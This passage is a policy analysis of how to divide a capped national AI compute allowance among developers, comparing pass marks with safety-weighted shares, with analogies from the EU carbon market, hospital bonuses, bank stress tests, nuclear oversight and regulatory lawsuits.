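Blunt limits can also be gamed, and Leicht considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project notes that if a company had to use most of its compute for outside customers, one of those customers could use it to generate training data and send the data back. The company would meet its quota while still advancing its own models. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data. Auditors can at least look for such a transaction, but proving that an assessor's judgement was too generous is much harder.

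Westover's argument is stronger for now, at least against using safety cases to divide compute. The August proposal's benefits depend on competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and the AI Futures Project itself warned that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Assessors would have an even harder job under a weighted share than under the rule Westover criticises, because they would have to judge how much better one company's safety case was than another's. The objection is weaker against a score based on specific safeguards that an inspector can check.

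### Making scores harder to game

A regulator could keep its tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because people learn how an evaluation works by watching its decisions, and insiders gain an advantage over outsiders. A weighted share would reveal more about the tests than a pass mark, which shows only whether the developer passed. Even if the regulator never published the scores, anyone could work out their ratios from the shares, so a developer could change one thing a year and see how its share changed.

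Secrecy could also push effort in the wrong direction under a pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who want to pass a test without knowing exactly how it weights different qualities. These people favour the qualities they expect to matter most and are most certain about. Suppose a developer knows that documents count for 1 point per unit of effort, while a secret test might count for anything between 0 and 2. Both are worth 1 on average, but documents are the more reliable way to pass. A developer that wanted the highest average score would have no reason to prefer documents, so the problem should be milder with a weighted share.

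Random audits work better against false claims. The second developer in the original example would gain 1.4 units if it exaggerated its score by 5 points. If auditors check one claim in ten and detect half of the false ones they check, they catch the exaggeration 5 percent of the time. The penalty then has to be at least 1.4 ÷ 0.05 = 28 units to deter the exaggeration, which is the developer's entire share for the year.

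The penalties needed under a pass mark are much larger. A developer with a true score of 49 gains 33.3 units by claiming one extra point, so at the same 5 percent the penalty would have to be 667 units, more than six years of the national allowance. Auditors would have to check every claim from developers just above the mark. Even then, if they missed half of the false claims, the penalty would have to be 67 units, or two years of the developer's compute. Auditors can also punish only false claims, so a long, accurate document about minor risks would pass any audit.

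A regulator could instead take compute away from developers after incidents, which are harder to fake than documents, though no penalty helps after an irreversible catastrophe. Developers might also stop looking for incidents. Westover warns that rules for blocking dangerous models would already discourage companies from releasing models publicly or running them on tests where they might behave badly, such as cybersecurity exercises. People might then underestimate what the models can do. To encourage honesty, the penalty for hiding an incident must be large enough to make up for the chance of not being caught. If a developer loses 5 points for a reported incident and the regulator discovers one in five hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one must exceed 25 points.

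The most promising remedy is to give credit only for safeguards that an evaluator has seen working, not for descriptions of them. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline could check this. To test a system that monitors AI agents, for example, they could stage a forbidden action without warning and see whether the system catches it. This remedy makes *b* smaller in the model and works with either design.

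It would also make *a* smaller for valuable work that nobody can verify yet, such as basic research into how to give a model the goals its developer intended. If the same staff do both this research and work that evaluators can test, they would shift toward the testable work. The AI Futures Project accepts that its risk-assessment scheme may not reward long-term safety research enough. The regulator could keep such research out of the score and cover it with a separate rule, like the group's proposed minimum for published safety research.

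## How have pass marks and graded rewards worked in other fields?

Regulators in other fields have used both designs, often within the same scheme, and the results don't clearly favour either. The rewards sometimes changed the results that regulators measured, but their effect on the outcomes regulators wanted was usually small or uncertain. These are only analogies, since none of the schemes dealt with AI or compute. The European Union's carbon market is the closest analogy because it also divides a capped quantity among companies.

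### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) caps the greenhouse gases that about 10,000 power plants, factories and other installations may emit. Operators must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, which they can buy at auction or from another company. *Conditionalities, Earmarking, Frontloading* (Nguyen and Moscovici, 2026) reports that the price has been around €70 in 2026. Manufacturers that might otherwise move production abroad get many of their allowances free.

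The free allocation depends on a benchmark, as López Hernández (2026) explains in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*. Regulators compare installations that make the same product by their emissions per tonne and set the benchmark at the average of the cleanest 10 percent. In the sectors most likely to relocate, each installation's free allocation is the benchmark multiplied by its output, before some adjustments.

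Suppose the benchmark is 1 allowance per tonne of product and two factories each make 100,000 tonnes, so both receive 100,000 allowances. The cleaner one emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, so it needs only 90,000 allowances and can sell the other 10,000 for €700,000. The dirtier one emits 1.5 tonnes and has to buy 50,000 allowances for €3.5 million. The reward is graded because the cleaner a factory is, the fewer of its allowances it needs. Christoph's proposed risk multiplier for AI developers would work in much the same way.

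The ETS also has the scaling step that a compute cap would need. The law reserves 57 percent of allowances for auction. If free allocations exceed the remainder, they are all multiplied by the same correction factor, which fell from 94.27 percent in 2013 to 78.01 percent in 2020. The current rules exempt the cleanest 10 percent of installations for each benchmark from such cuts. If four developers together claimed 125 units of a 100-unit compute allowance, each would normally get 80 percent of its claim. If the safest developer had claimed 25 units and was exempt, the other three would get 75 percent of their claims.

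In 2023 the EU added pass-fail conditions to this graded system. An installation can lose 20 percent of its free allowances for failing either of the first two, and loses no more for failing both. The first requires companies that must have regular energy audits to carry out the auditors' recommendations. The second requires the dirtiest fifth of installations for each product to have an approved plan for becoming climate neutral. Under a third condition, district heating operators can get extra free allowances if they invest at least as much as those allowances are worth.

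The audit condition is fairly mild, even though an installation with 100,000 free allowances has €1.4 million a year at stake. Under the European Commission's *Guidance on conditionality of free allocation* (2024), a company can ignore a recommendation that would take more than three years to pay for itself. It can also ignore one that would cost more than 5 percent of the installation's turnover, 25 percent of its profit, or half the yearly value of the allowances at stake, which is €700,000 here. The condition therefore only forces companies to take fairly cheap measures that soon pay for themselves, and a well-run company might have taken many of them anyway.

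An installation also keeps its full allocation if the audit made no relevant recommendations. For the 2026–2030 allocation, regulators look at recommendations from 2019 to 2022. Auditors wrote all of these before the reform became law, so they had little reason to leave any out to protect their clients. In the next round, auditors and clients will know that ignoring a recommendation can reduce the allocation. If a compute regulator penalised developers for ignoring assessors' recommendations, assessors would have a reason to withhold them from the first round.

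The second condition is easier to meet with paperwork, because a very dirty installation can keep all its free allowances by getting a plan approved.

These conditions first apply to allocations from 2026, so it is too early to judge their effects. The longer record of free allocation is discouraging. Nguyen and Moscovici report that emissions from power plants and factories fell by roughly half between 2008 and 2025. Power generation, where companies mostly have to buy their allowances, accounted for nearly three quarters of the decline. Emissions from industry, which gets many allowances free, fell by only 21 percent.

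This comparison can't isolate the effect of free allowances. Governments also spent close to €80 billion a year supporting renewable energy between 2015 and 2020, and steelmakers and chemical companies have fewer practical alternatives to fossil fuels than power companies do. Some of the fall in industrial emissions came from lower production, including a 20 percent drop in cement output between 2020 and 2023.

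A factory that emits one tonne less can sell an allowance for €70, whether it paid for that allowance or not, so in theory free allowances shouldn't weaken the incentive to cut emissions. But Nguyen and Moscovici point out that the three largest steelmakers received €25.73 billion in free allowances between 2021 and 2025 and committed only €3.2 billion of their own capital to decarbonisation. The ratchet effect may partly explain this. Regulators recalculate the benchmarks from the recent emissions of the cleanest plants, so an industry that improves quickly can expect fewer free allowances later. The law softens this effect by keeping each benchmark's annual fall between 0.3 and 2.5 percent.

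The European Commission concedes in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that free allocation has not driven transformational change in many sectors, including steel, cement and chemicals. It proposes adding conditions, so that from 2031 every company that wanted free allowances would have to submit a verified plan for investing in decarbonisation. According to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), companies would get 80 percent of their free allowances when regulators approved the plan, and the other 20 percent only if they had demonstrably cut emissions by the end of each five-year period. Most of the free allocation would therefore depend on having an approved plan, although the carbon price would still reward companies for each tonne of emissions they avoided.

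The UK ETS Authority, which oversees Britain's own carbon market, came to the opposite conclusion. It decided against conditions on free allowances because it expected them to create administrative work and do little for decarbonisation. An earlier EU scheme gives some support to that view. It let some countries give their power companies free allowances to pay for modernisation. EUbusiness reports that EU auditors found these countries' power sectors decarbonised significantly more slowly than those of other members. Companies often used the investment to improve existing coal and lignite plants, which evidently counted as modernisation. Countries such as Poland relied heavily on coal to begin with, so the allowances may not have caused the slow progress.

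The ETS is a good guide to the arithmetic of dividing a capped quantity, but a bad division rule would do more damage under a compute cap. The ETS caps emissions, which are the harm itself, so total emissions stay under the cap even if the benchmarks reward the wrong companies. A compute cap limits an ingredient of AI, so if the safety scores are wrong, developers could use the same amount of compute in more dangerous ways.

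### Bonuses for hospitals and family doctors

The American Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme resembles a safety-weighted share in that hospitals compete for a fixed pot of money. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, withholds part of its payments to hospitals and returns the money according to their performance. The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance worked this time, right?* notes that the programme is meant to be budget neutral, and that about 1,700 hospitals gained and 1,360 lost in 2015. *The effects of Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program* (Ryan, 2016) reports that the amount at stake rose from 1 percent of revenue in 2013 to 2 percent by 2017.

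Unlike Medicare's scheme, a safety-weighted share would divide the entire allowance in proportion to score. If a compute regulator copied Medicare, it would split 98 of its 100 units equally and only 2 by score. In the four-developer example, the developer with a score of 80 would then get 25.1 units and the one with a score of 40 would get 24.8. If all 100 units were divided by score, they would get 32 and 16.

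Figueroa and colleagues (2016) found little evidence that the hospital programme had improved outcomes compared with hospitals that were ineligible for it, Healthcare Dive reports. They looked at deaths within 30 days from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Their data covered 2.4 million patients at 4,267 hospitals, 2,919 of them in the programme, from 2008 to 2013. The data ended when only 1 percent of revenue was at stake.

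Ryan and colleagues (2017) studied the programme's first four years and, according to the American Hospital Association, found that hospitals in the programme improved no more than others on standard procedures or patients' experience. The programme was associated with fewer deaths among pneumonia patients, but not among patients with heart attacks or heart failure. One good result out of three could be real or due to chance. Both studies also compared hospitals in the programme with hospitals outside it, which may differ in ways that affect how quickly they improve.

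The small stakes are one plausible explanation. GAO found that most hospitals gained or lost less than half of one percent of their payments each year. A hospital that receives $100 million from Medicare would typically have gained or lost less than $500,000, and improving care enough to change its payment might well have cost more. GAO also found that most quality trends had not shifted noticeably since the programme began. Hospital officials said the programme had reinforced work they were already doing but had not led to major changes.

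Britain tried much larger rewards. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which started in 2004, the National Health Service paid family practices for their performance on many indicators, such as how many patients with a given illness had received a particular test. Payments rose with the proportion of patients covered, up to a limit, and in the early years made up roughly a quarter of practices' income.

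In 2014 the health service stopped paying for some of the indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) used electronic medical records from 2010 to 2017 to compare trends before and after the change for 12 indicators that lost their payments and 6 that kept them.

Performance on the 12 indicators that lost their payments fell immediately. Three years later it was still significantly lower on all of them, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Thyroid tests for patients with underactive thyroids had fallen by 9.2 percent, and a blood-sugar test for patients with serious mental illness had fallen by 37.5 percent. Four of the six indicators that kept their payments showed no clinically important change.

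Part of the decline was probably only in record-keeping, because doctors may still provide care that they are no longer paid to record. But Minchin and colleagues also found declines in laboratory testing, which suggests that patients received less of that care. The payments had apparently encouraged both more care and better records of it, as the model of real work and presentation would predict.

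A compute regulator could run a similar test by no longer giving credit for one safeguard, then checking whether developers' reports about it and automatically generated computer records changed. If the reports became less detailed but the records stayed the same, the credit had mostly encouraged documentation. This test would be too risky for an important safeguard, because developers might abandon it.

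The British study shows that rewards can change what professionals do, and that the change may not last once the rewards stop. It doesn't compare a graded reward with a pass mark, and it provides little evidence about whether patients became healthier. A developer could likewise respond to rewards by running more safety tests without making its models any less dangerous.

### From approving banks' plans to grading their risk

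American bank regulation moved from a pass-fail rule towards a graded one. Since 2011, the Federal Reserve has required large banks to submit plans for their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. It also runs stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Originally, the Federal Reserve could object to a plan because the bank would have too little capital left after such a recession, or because it judged the bank's planning process to be poor. A bank whose plan failed couldn't go ahead with its planned dividends and share buybacks.

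The Federal Reserve first dropped objections based on its judgement of a bank's planning. Its 2019 *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* ended them for any bank that had faced this assessment four years in a row and passed in the fourth. When it next changed the rules, the Federal Reserve noted that by 2020 every bank covered by the rule had passed enough evaluations to be exempt. The banks may have become better at planning, or the assessors may have become easier to satisfy, and a pass-fail record can't show which. Once every company passes, the record also no longer helps a regulator tell them apart.

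The numerical part became a graded requirement. Large banks already had to hold a capital buffer above their minimum, equal to 2.5 percent of their assets weighted by risk. From October 2020, the Federal Reserve replaced this fixed figure with one that depends on each bank's stress test, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Board Establishes Stress Capital Buffer for Large Banks* describes. The new buffer, also a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the test's imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent.

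A bank whose capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent in the test, and whose dividends amount to 0.5 percent, must hold a buffer of 3.5 percent. If it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, reducing the modelled fall by 0.1 percentage points lets it hold $1 billion less capital. For a second bank with the same dividends, whose ratio falls by only 1.2 points, the calculated buffer is 1.7 percent. It must still hold the minimum of 2.5 percent, so it gains nothing by becoming slightly safer. Even this graded rule therefore rewards improvement only when a bank's calculated buffer is above the minimum.

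Another difference, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, is that the old rule assessed banks at one point in time, so their capital could decline, within limits, between tests. The buffer applies every day, and a bank that dips into it faces limits on its payouts. An annual pass mark for compute would similarly let a developer relax after passing, although a regulator could fix that by testing more often, without introducing graded rewards.

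A change in design can also hide a change in strictness. The Federal Reserve said that its 2020 rule, *Regulations Q, Y, and YY*, preserved strong capital requirements for large banks. Governor Lael Brainard voted against the rule. She expected it to reduce the banks' core capital by $120 billion, or 10 percent, according to Reg Report's *Fed sets final rule for ‘stress capital buffer,’ issues 2020 CCAR instructions* (2020). A government that replaced a pass mark with a weighted share could likewise demand less safety overall.

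It is hard to tell whether the new buffer made banks safer, because it took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic, when government support was also protecting banks and their borrowers.

Grading made banks' capital requirements swing from year to year, because the recession scenario and the results change. If a harsher scenario raised the modelled loss of the bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets from 3 to 4 points, the bank would need another $10 billion in capital even if its business hadn't changed. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to reduce these swings.

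Averaging would also make safety scores less noisy, but it would be slower to reflect real changes in safety. If luck gives a developer's annual score a standard deviation of 5 points, independently each year, the two-year average has a standard deviation of about 3.5. But if the developer's true safety fell from 80 to 40, the average would still be about 60 in the first year after the fall. This delay is more dangerous in AI, where a developer can replace its most capable model several times in two years.

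The banking rule also relied on better data. The Federal Reserve applies a common scenario to every bank and can draw on records of losses from earlier recessions. It left its judgement of banks' planning out of the buffer. Most assessments of AI companies are much closer to that judgement than to a loss estimate in dollars. Banks don't compete for a fixed total of capital either, so an error that raises one bank's buffer doesn't automatically lower another's.

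### Why the nuclear regulator stopped rating plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave up one set of reactor grades and introduced another, with different consequences. In the first set, used in the 1970s, the lowest letter grade was a C, which meant acceptable. Three Mile Island received B's before its meltdown in 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. A scale with no failing grade is a poor warning system, although one accident doesn't prove that the grades were useless, since even a good measure of risk will sometimes miss.

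After the accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), which rated plants in four to seven broad areas over periods of about 18 to 24 months. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, criticises the breadth of the areas and the length of the periods. Assessors had so much material that they could easily find a few examples to support an opinion they already held.

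The NRC's commissioners also questioned SALP, and in 1997 they told staff to re-examine its value and whether plants needed numerical ratings at all (NRC staff paper, 1997). The agency suspended SALP in late 1998 and introduced the Reactor Oversight Process at every operating commercial plant on 2 April 2000. The NRC has said that its earlier methods did not always focus on the most important safety issues and were at times redundant, inefficient and too subjective.

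The replacement still sorts plants by performance. Every quarter, the NRC combines its inspectors' findings with nearly two dozen indicators that plant owners submit, then places each reactor in one of five columns. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) says that reactors in the first column get the standard inspections, those in the second and third get extra scrutiny from a regional office, and those in the fourth and fifth get heightened attention from the whole agency.

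Much of the assessment that relied on general impressions under SALP now relies on fixed thresholds. According to a staff paper from NRC (2000), these thresholds set a level of performance at which the agency needs only its standard inspections. A plant gets no further reward for exceeding that level, so the level works like a pass mark. Below it, the consequences increase in steps.

There is little evidence that this made reactors safer. In an early review, NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*, the nuclear industry said that the new process was more objective, and other stakeholders did not answer the question. Lochbaum, who often criticised the agency, called it "less imperfect" than SALP. But the NRC reported that automatic shutdowns, significant safety problems and outages caused by faulty equipment had already become less common under the old system, and it credited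 both the industry and its own regulation. Those improvements can't be evidence for the new process because they came before it.

The most useful lesson for compute is that a rough score is better suited to directing inspections than to allocating rewards. If the NRC wrongly puts a safe reactor in the second column, the reactor gets extra inspections, which may well reveal the mistake. A compute regulator that underrates a developer takes away compute and gives it to competitors, without learning anything more about whether the score was right.

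The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index judge broad domains, much as SALP's assessors did. The index could still help a regulator choose which developers to examine first.

### What was measured and how much was at stake

Across these fields, finely graded rewards depended mostly on things regulators could count, such as tonnes of gas, patients tested or modelled losses. When regulators had to judge whether a company had a good plan or sound management, they tended to use pass-fail decisions or a few broad categories. The EU approves or rejects a climate plan, for example, and the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's planning process. But the NRC abandoned SALP, which graded plants' overall performance, and the Federal Reserve ended its pass-fail objections to banks' planning.

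Regulators tend to make only coarse decisions about questions that depend on judgement. This gives pass marks some support, since most of what assessors can currently say about AI safety is judgement. But it is far from proving the case for them, because regulators also choose their methods for political and practical reasons. Countable measures can fail too, as the modest results of the American hospital programme show.

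The size of the reward matters just as much when applying this evidence to compute. Take the second developer in the running example, which has a score of 70 and a weighted share of 28 units:

| Event | Compute gained or lost |
|---|---|
| A change as large as most hospitals' bonus or penalty | Less than 0.14 units |
| One more point of safety score under weighting | 0.29 units |
| A cut equal to everything Medicare put at stake by 2017 | 0.56 units |
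| A cut as large as the EU's for ignoring an energy audit | 5.6 units |
| Losing eligibility under a pass mark | All 28 units |

Under weighting, five more points would earn this developer 1.4 units, proportionally about ten times what most hospitals could gain or lose in payments. The hospital results are therefore weak evidence that weighted shares of compute would fail. They are better evidence against a cautious version in which the score affected only a small part of each developer's compute, because that version might cost a lot to administer and change very little.

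Larger stakes would also make errors and paperwork more valuable to the firms being assessed, and a pure pass mark would put more at stake than nearly anything in these four fields. A factory that ignores its energy audit keeps 80 percent of its free allowances and can buy more. A bank whose capital plan failed had to limit its payouts but could stay open. Most reactors that miss a threshold get more inspections and keep running. A frontier developer that failed a pass mark for compute would lose its whole allocation, and under a binding cap without resale it could not get more elsewhere.

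## Which design is more exposed to lawsuits and favouritism?

A safety-weighted share would probably lead to more lawsuits than a pass mark, because every point of a developer's score affects how much compute it gets. Under a pass mark, though, a developer that fails would have a very strong reason to sue. Favouritism depends more on how far the regulator relies on judgement than on which design it uses. Judges are reluctant to overrule that judgement, so a regulator that relies on it heavily may be both harder to sue successfully and freer to favour some developers.

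No court is known to have ruled on a division of compute, so the cases come from other fields and are analogies.

### What a developer could challenge

In the United States, a developer could challenge the rule itself, the way the regulator applied it, or the procedure the regulator followed. The main law is the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary", "capricious" or otherwise unlawful.

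Under this standard, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and drew a rational conclusion from the facts. They can't replace the agency's score with their own, but the agency can lose if it ignores an important part of the problem, breaks its own rules, or treats similar cases differently without explaining why.

Until 2024, courts also generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still give agencies considerable deference on other matters, as the law firm Carlton Fields points out in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*.

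If Congress told a regulator to divide compute "according to safety", a judge would decide whether "safety" includes protecting models from thieves. If Congress instead told the regulator to choose the factors and their weights, the judge would mostly check that the regulator had chosen rationally and explained its reasons. This explicit authority matters more for weighted shares than for pass-fail thresholds, because the regulator has to choose the factors, their weights and how steeply shares rise with the score.

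### What a disputed point is worth

Suppose the national allowance is worth $100 billion a year, so each of its 100 units is worth $1 billion. In the four-developer example, the second developer has a score of 70. Under weighting, it would gain about $290 million from one more point and about $110 million if a rival lost a point.

If a lawsuit costs $5 million, the developer should sue even with a 2 percent chance of raising its own score by a point, or a 5 percent chance of lowering the rival's by a point. A score with 37 indicators, like the AI Safety Index, would give four developers 148 grades to argue about. Each developer would want to raise its own 37 grades and lower the other 111.

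With a pass mark of 50 and equal shares, most of those grades aren't worth disputing. The third developer, with a score of 60, gains nothing from a 61. But if its score were 49, a successful challenge would win it a third of the allowance, worth $33 billion. Suing would then be worthwhile even with a one in 6,000 chance of winning.

Developers have a reason to attack their rivals' scores under a pass mark too. If the third developer had 51 points and the other two got its score reduced to 49, each would gain $16.7 billion. A pass mark leads to fewer attacks on rivals, but makes any developer near the mark a very attractive target.

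### Insurers and their stars

Lawsuits over Medicare Advantage, the American scheme of private health plans for older and disabled people, show that even small details can be disputed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives each plan one to five stars on dozens of measures, then combines these into an overall rating, rounded to the nearest half star. A plan with at least four stars overall qualifies for higher payments.

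CMS grades the plans on a curve, resetting the cut-offs between stars each year. Its rules stop most cut-offs from moving by more than 5 percentage points from one year to the next. For the 2024 ratings, CMS began removing extreme results before setting the cut-offs, which tended to raise the cut-offs. To stop the 5-point limit from delaying this change, it recalculated the previous year's cut-offs as if it had removed extreme results then too.

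Suppose the cut-off for a star was 80 last year and would be 88 this year without the limit. The limit holds it to 85, so a plan with 86 earns the star. If CMS recalculates last year's cut-off as 84, this year's cut-off can rise to 88 and the plan loses the star.

CMS had described the recalculation in notes published with its rule, but not in the rule's text. In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024) that the text referred to the actual cut-offs. The error had lowered SCAN's rating by half a star and cost the nonprofit insurer about $250 million. Four days later, another judge in the same court agreed in *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra* (2024). CMS lost because it hadn't put the change in the rule's text, though SCAN didn't dispute that CMS had the power to make the change.

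In November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas decided *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a dispute over a single phone call. CMS tests whether insurers' call centres can help people who speak little English. A French-speaking test caller reached a representative, heard a voice cut out, said "Hello?" and waited. The representative ended the call after about eight minutes.

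CMS counted the call as a failure. That single failure reduced the call centre's rating from five stars to four, which lowered several plans' overall ratings by half a star. Under CMS's guidelines, the caller should have asked an introductory question but did not. The judge ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. CMS planned to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth ‘Star Rating’ Decision* (2025).

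Other insurers later had less success. Humana (2025) complained that CMS had lowered the ratings of at least a dozen of its largest plans because of three calls. Healthcare Dive reports that a Texas judge dismissed Humana's first suit in July 2025 because it had sued before finishing its appeal within CMS. Humana sued again and lost in October, when the judge upheld CMS's policy of not letting call centres ring back after a dropped call. Analysts thought the lower ratings could cost Humana more than $1 billion in revenue the next year, according to Healthcare Dive. In *Alignment Healthcare, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), the insurer lost on most points, but the judge threw out one plan's ratings because CMS had wrongly included two appeals in them.

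In the SCAN, Elevance and UnitedHealthcare cases, the insurers won by showing that CMS had not followed its own published method. Humana lost because it attacked a policy the judge considered lawful. A detailed formula gives judges something definite to enforce, so it can make a regulator's mistakes easier to prove in court.

CMS rounds its ratings, so these cases aren't a pure test of weighted shares. If an overall rating were the plain average of 42 measures, losing one star on one measure would lower it by only 0.024 stars. A single call could lower a plan's rating by half a star only because the plan was close to a cut-off. Under a weighted share without rounding, the same call would have changed much less, although if the stakes were as high as they are for compute, even that small change might have been worth a lawsuit.

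Missouri combined detailed scores with an all-or-nothing result when it awarded its first medical cannabis licences. It scored roughly 2,200 applications and gave about 340 licences to the highest scorers. More than 800 rejected applicants appealed, and many complained that graders had given different scores to nearly identical answers. Near the cut-off, a single point could decide whether an applicant got a licence.

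### Six years of fighting over a pass mark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a pass mark to vaping products. By law, it must refuse a new product unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) says companies applied for more than 6 million products by the September 2020 deadline. As of January 2025, the FDA had authorised 34 products. An advocacy group's president said the FDA had denied over 26 million applications for flavoured products, according to Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*.

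The FDA reasoned that sweet flavours attract teenagers, so it would approve a flavoured product only with good evidence that it helped adult smokers quit or switch more than a tobacco-flavoured one did. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the FDA had told them to expect one test and then applied another. By January 2024, five federal appeals courts had ruled for the FDA and two against it, the National Law Review reports.

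In April 2025 the Supreme Court voted 9–0 largely in favour of the FDA (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*). The justices asked whether the agency had changed its position and, if so, whether it had given good reasons. They found its decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours, and types of device. They sent back to the lower court the question of whether the FDA's refusal to read the companies' marketing plans mattered.

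In June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld another denial in *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (Wilson, 2026). The court rejected the argument that "appropriate for the protection of the public health" was unconstitutionally vague. Judge Wilson reasoned that the phrase only guides the FDA's decisions, and that the actual prohibition, on selling a product without approval, is clear.

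Eight weeks later, another Fifth Circuit panel ruled against the FDA in seven combined cases. In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the panel held that the comparison with tobacco-flavoured products was a binding rule, so the FDA should have published it and invited comments before using it. The Supreme Court and the June panel had both left that question open. Companies were still finding new grounds to challenge the same pass mark almost six years after the deadline.

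A compute regulator would have far fewer applicants, so it wouldn't face lawsuits on this scale. But one rejected frontier developer could afford to try every argument the vaping companies tried. The FDA was vulnerable because it made pass-or-fail decisions under a standard that was open to interpretation. A compute pass mark based on safety cases would have the same weakness.

Many different parties may also be able to sue. In a second case in 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that shops could sue over the FDA's refusal to approve a manufacturer's product, because the law allowed a challenge by "any person adversely affected". The Congressional Research Service notes that manufacturers could then join with a shop in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi to bring their case before the Fifth Circuit, which had issued the opinions most favourable to them. If a compute law used the same phrase, a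 developer's rivals and large customers might be able to sue over its score.

Graded rules can face the NicQuid objection too. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests, which help set each large bank's capital requirement. They argued that the Federal Reserve should have invited public comments on the models and recession scenarios behind the results. The Federal Reserve had announced the day before that it planned to seek comments on changes to the tests, and in 2025 it proposed to publish the models.

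This is awkward for a compute regulator that wants to keep its safety tests secret. It could publish how it chooses and weights the tests while keeping the individual questions secret, preferably with explicit permission from Congress.

### Correcting a mistake under a fixed cap

After losing in court to SCAN and Elevance, CMS recalculated every plan's 2024 rating. Coleman, Duran and Lazio (2024), in *Update to 2025 Quality Bonus Payment Determinations*, told insurers that CMS would use the new ratings for payments only where they were higher. SCAN Health Plan's executives estimated that insurers could receive more than $1 billion extra as a result. The judge in the *Elevance* case had noticed that changing one plan's rating might affect others, but neither side had raised the issue.

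CMS could be this generous because its total payments weren't fixed. Under a compute cap, somebody has to give up the compute that a successful appeal awards. Suppose a court raises the third developer's score from 60 to 70:

| Developer | Share before | Share after, within the cap | Share after, if nobody loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 30.8 | 32 |
| Second | 28 | 26.9 | 28 |
| Third | 24 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
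| Fourth | 16 | 15.4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 102.9 |

The other three developers would lose compute without having done anything wrong, so they would want to oppose the appeal in court. They may also have started training runs that they could no longer finish.

The EU's carbon market shows that a lawsuit over a fixed total can also leave the companies that bring it with less. Borealis and other firms challenged the correction factor that cuts free emission allowances to fit the available total. In April 2016, the EU Court of Justice agreed that the factor was invalid because the European Commission had used the wrong emissions data. Those data had made the available total too high, so when the Commission corrected them, the factor for 2020 fell from 82.44 to 78.01 percent. A factory with a claim to 100,000 allowances that year would get about 78,000 instead of 82,400.

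The court limited the disruption by giving the Commission ten months to fix the factor and leaving earlier allocations in place. A compute regulator would need similar protection, because it can't take back chip-hours that a developer has already used. An error in a scaling factor would affect everyone under either design.

### Punishing a company the government dislikes

The AI Futures Project points out that a government can misuse judgement-based risk assessment more easily than uniform limits on compute. If every company faces the same cap on the fraction of its compute it can use for research, the government can't set a tougher limit for one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could check how it had used its chips. With a risk assessment, the result depends on an assessor's opinion, and nobody can prove it was biased.

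The worry is realistic, given the unexplained blocks on model releases that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes.

Uniform limits can still favour some companies over others. A rule that 70 percent of compute must serve customers would require little change from a company that already uses 65 percent that way, but a lot from one that uses 20 percent. A government could choose the percentage to help or hurt a particular company.

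Safety-weighted shares make mild favouritism easier to hide than a pass-fail threshold does. Suppose officials take 5 points off the second developer's score of 70 every year, which cuts its share from 28 to 26.5 units. If unbiased scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, one low score looks normal. Even an investigator who knew the developer's true score would need about four years of results to be reasonably sure of the bias. By then the developer would have lost about 6 units, worth $6 billion.

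Officials would have to take more than 20 points off the same developer's score to make it fail a pass mark of 50, and a deduction that large would be hard to explain. But a developer with a true score of 52 could lose all its compute because of a 3-point bias. A pass mark therefore protects clearly safe developers from small biases but leaves borderline ones very exposed. Officials could also favour a company when they choose the pass mark or the rule for dividing compute among the developers that pass.

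Courts offer limited protection against favouritism. UnitedHealthcare argued that CMS had treated it unfairly because it had once cancelled a failed test call to Elevance. The judge rejected the comparison because Elevance's call had never connected and nobody could tell whose equipment was at fault. If judges can distinguish two phone calls this easily, a developer will struggle to prove that its safety case deserved the same score as a rival's. The same problem would arise whenever officials compare rivals on broad merits, as the Federal Communications Commission did in its long, unpredictable hearings to choose between applicants for broadcasting licences.

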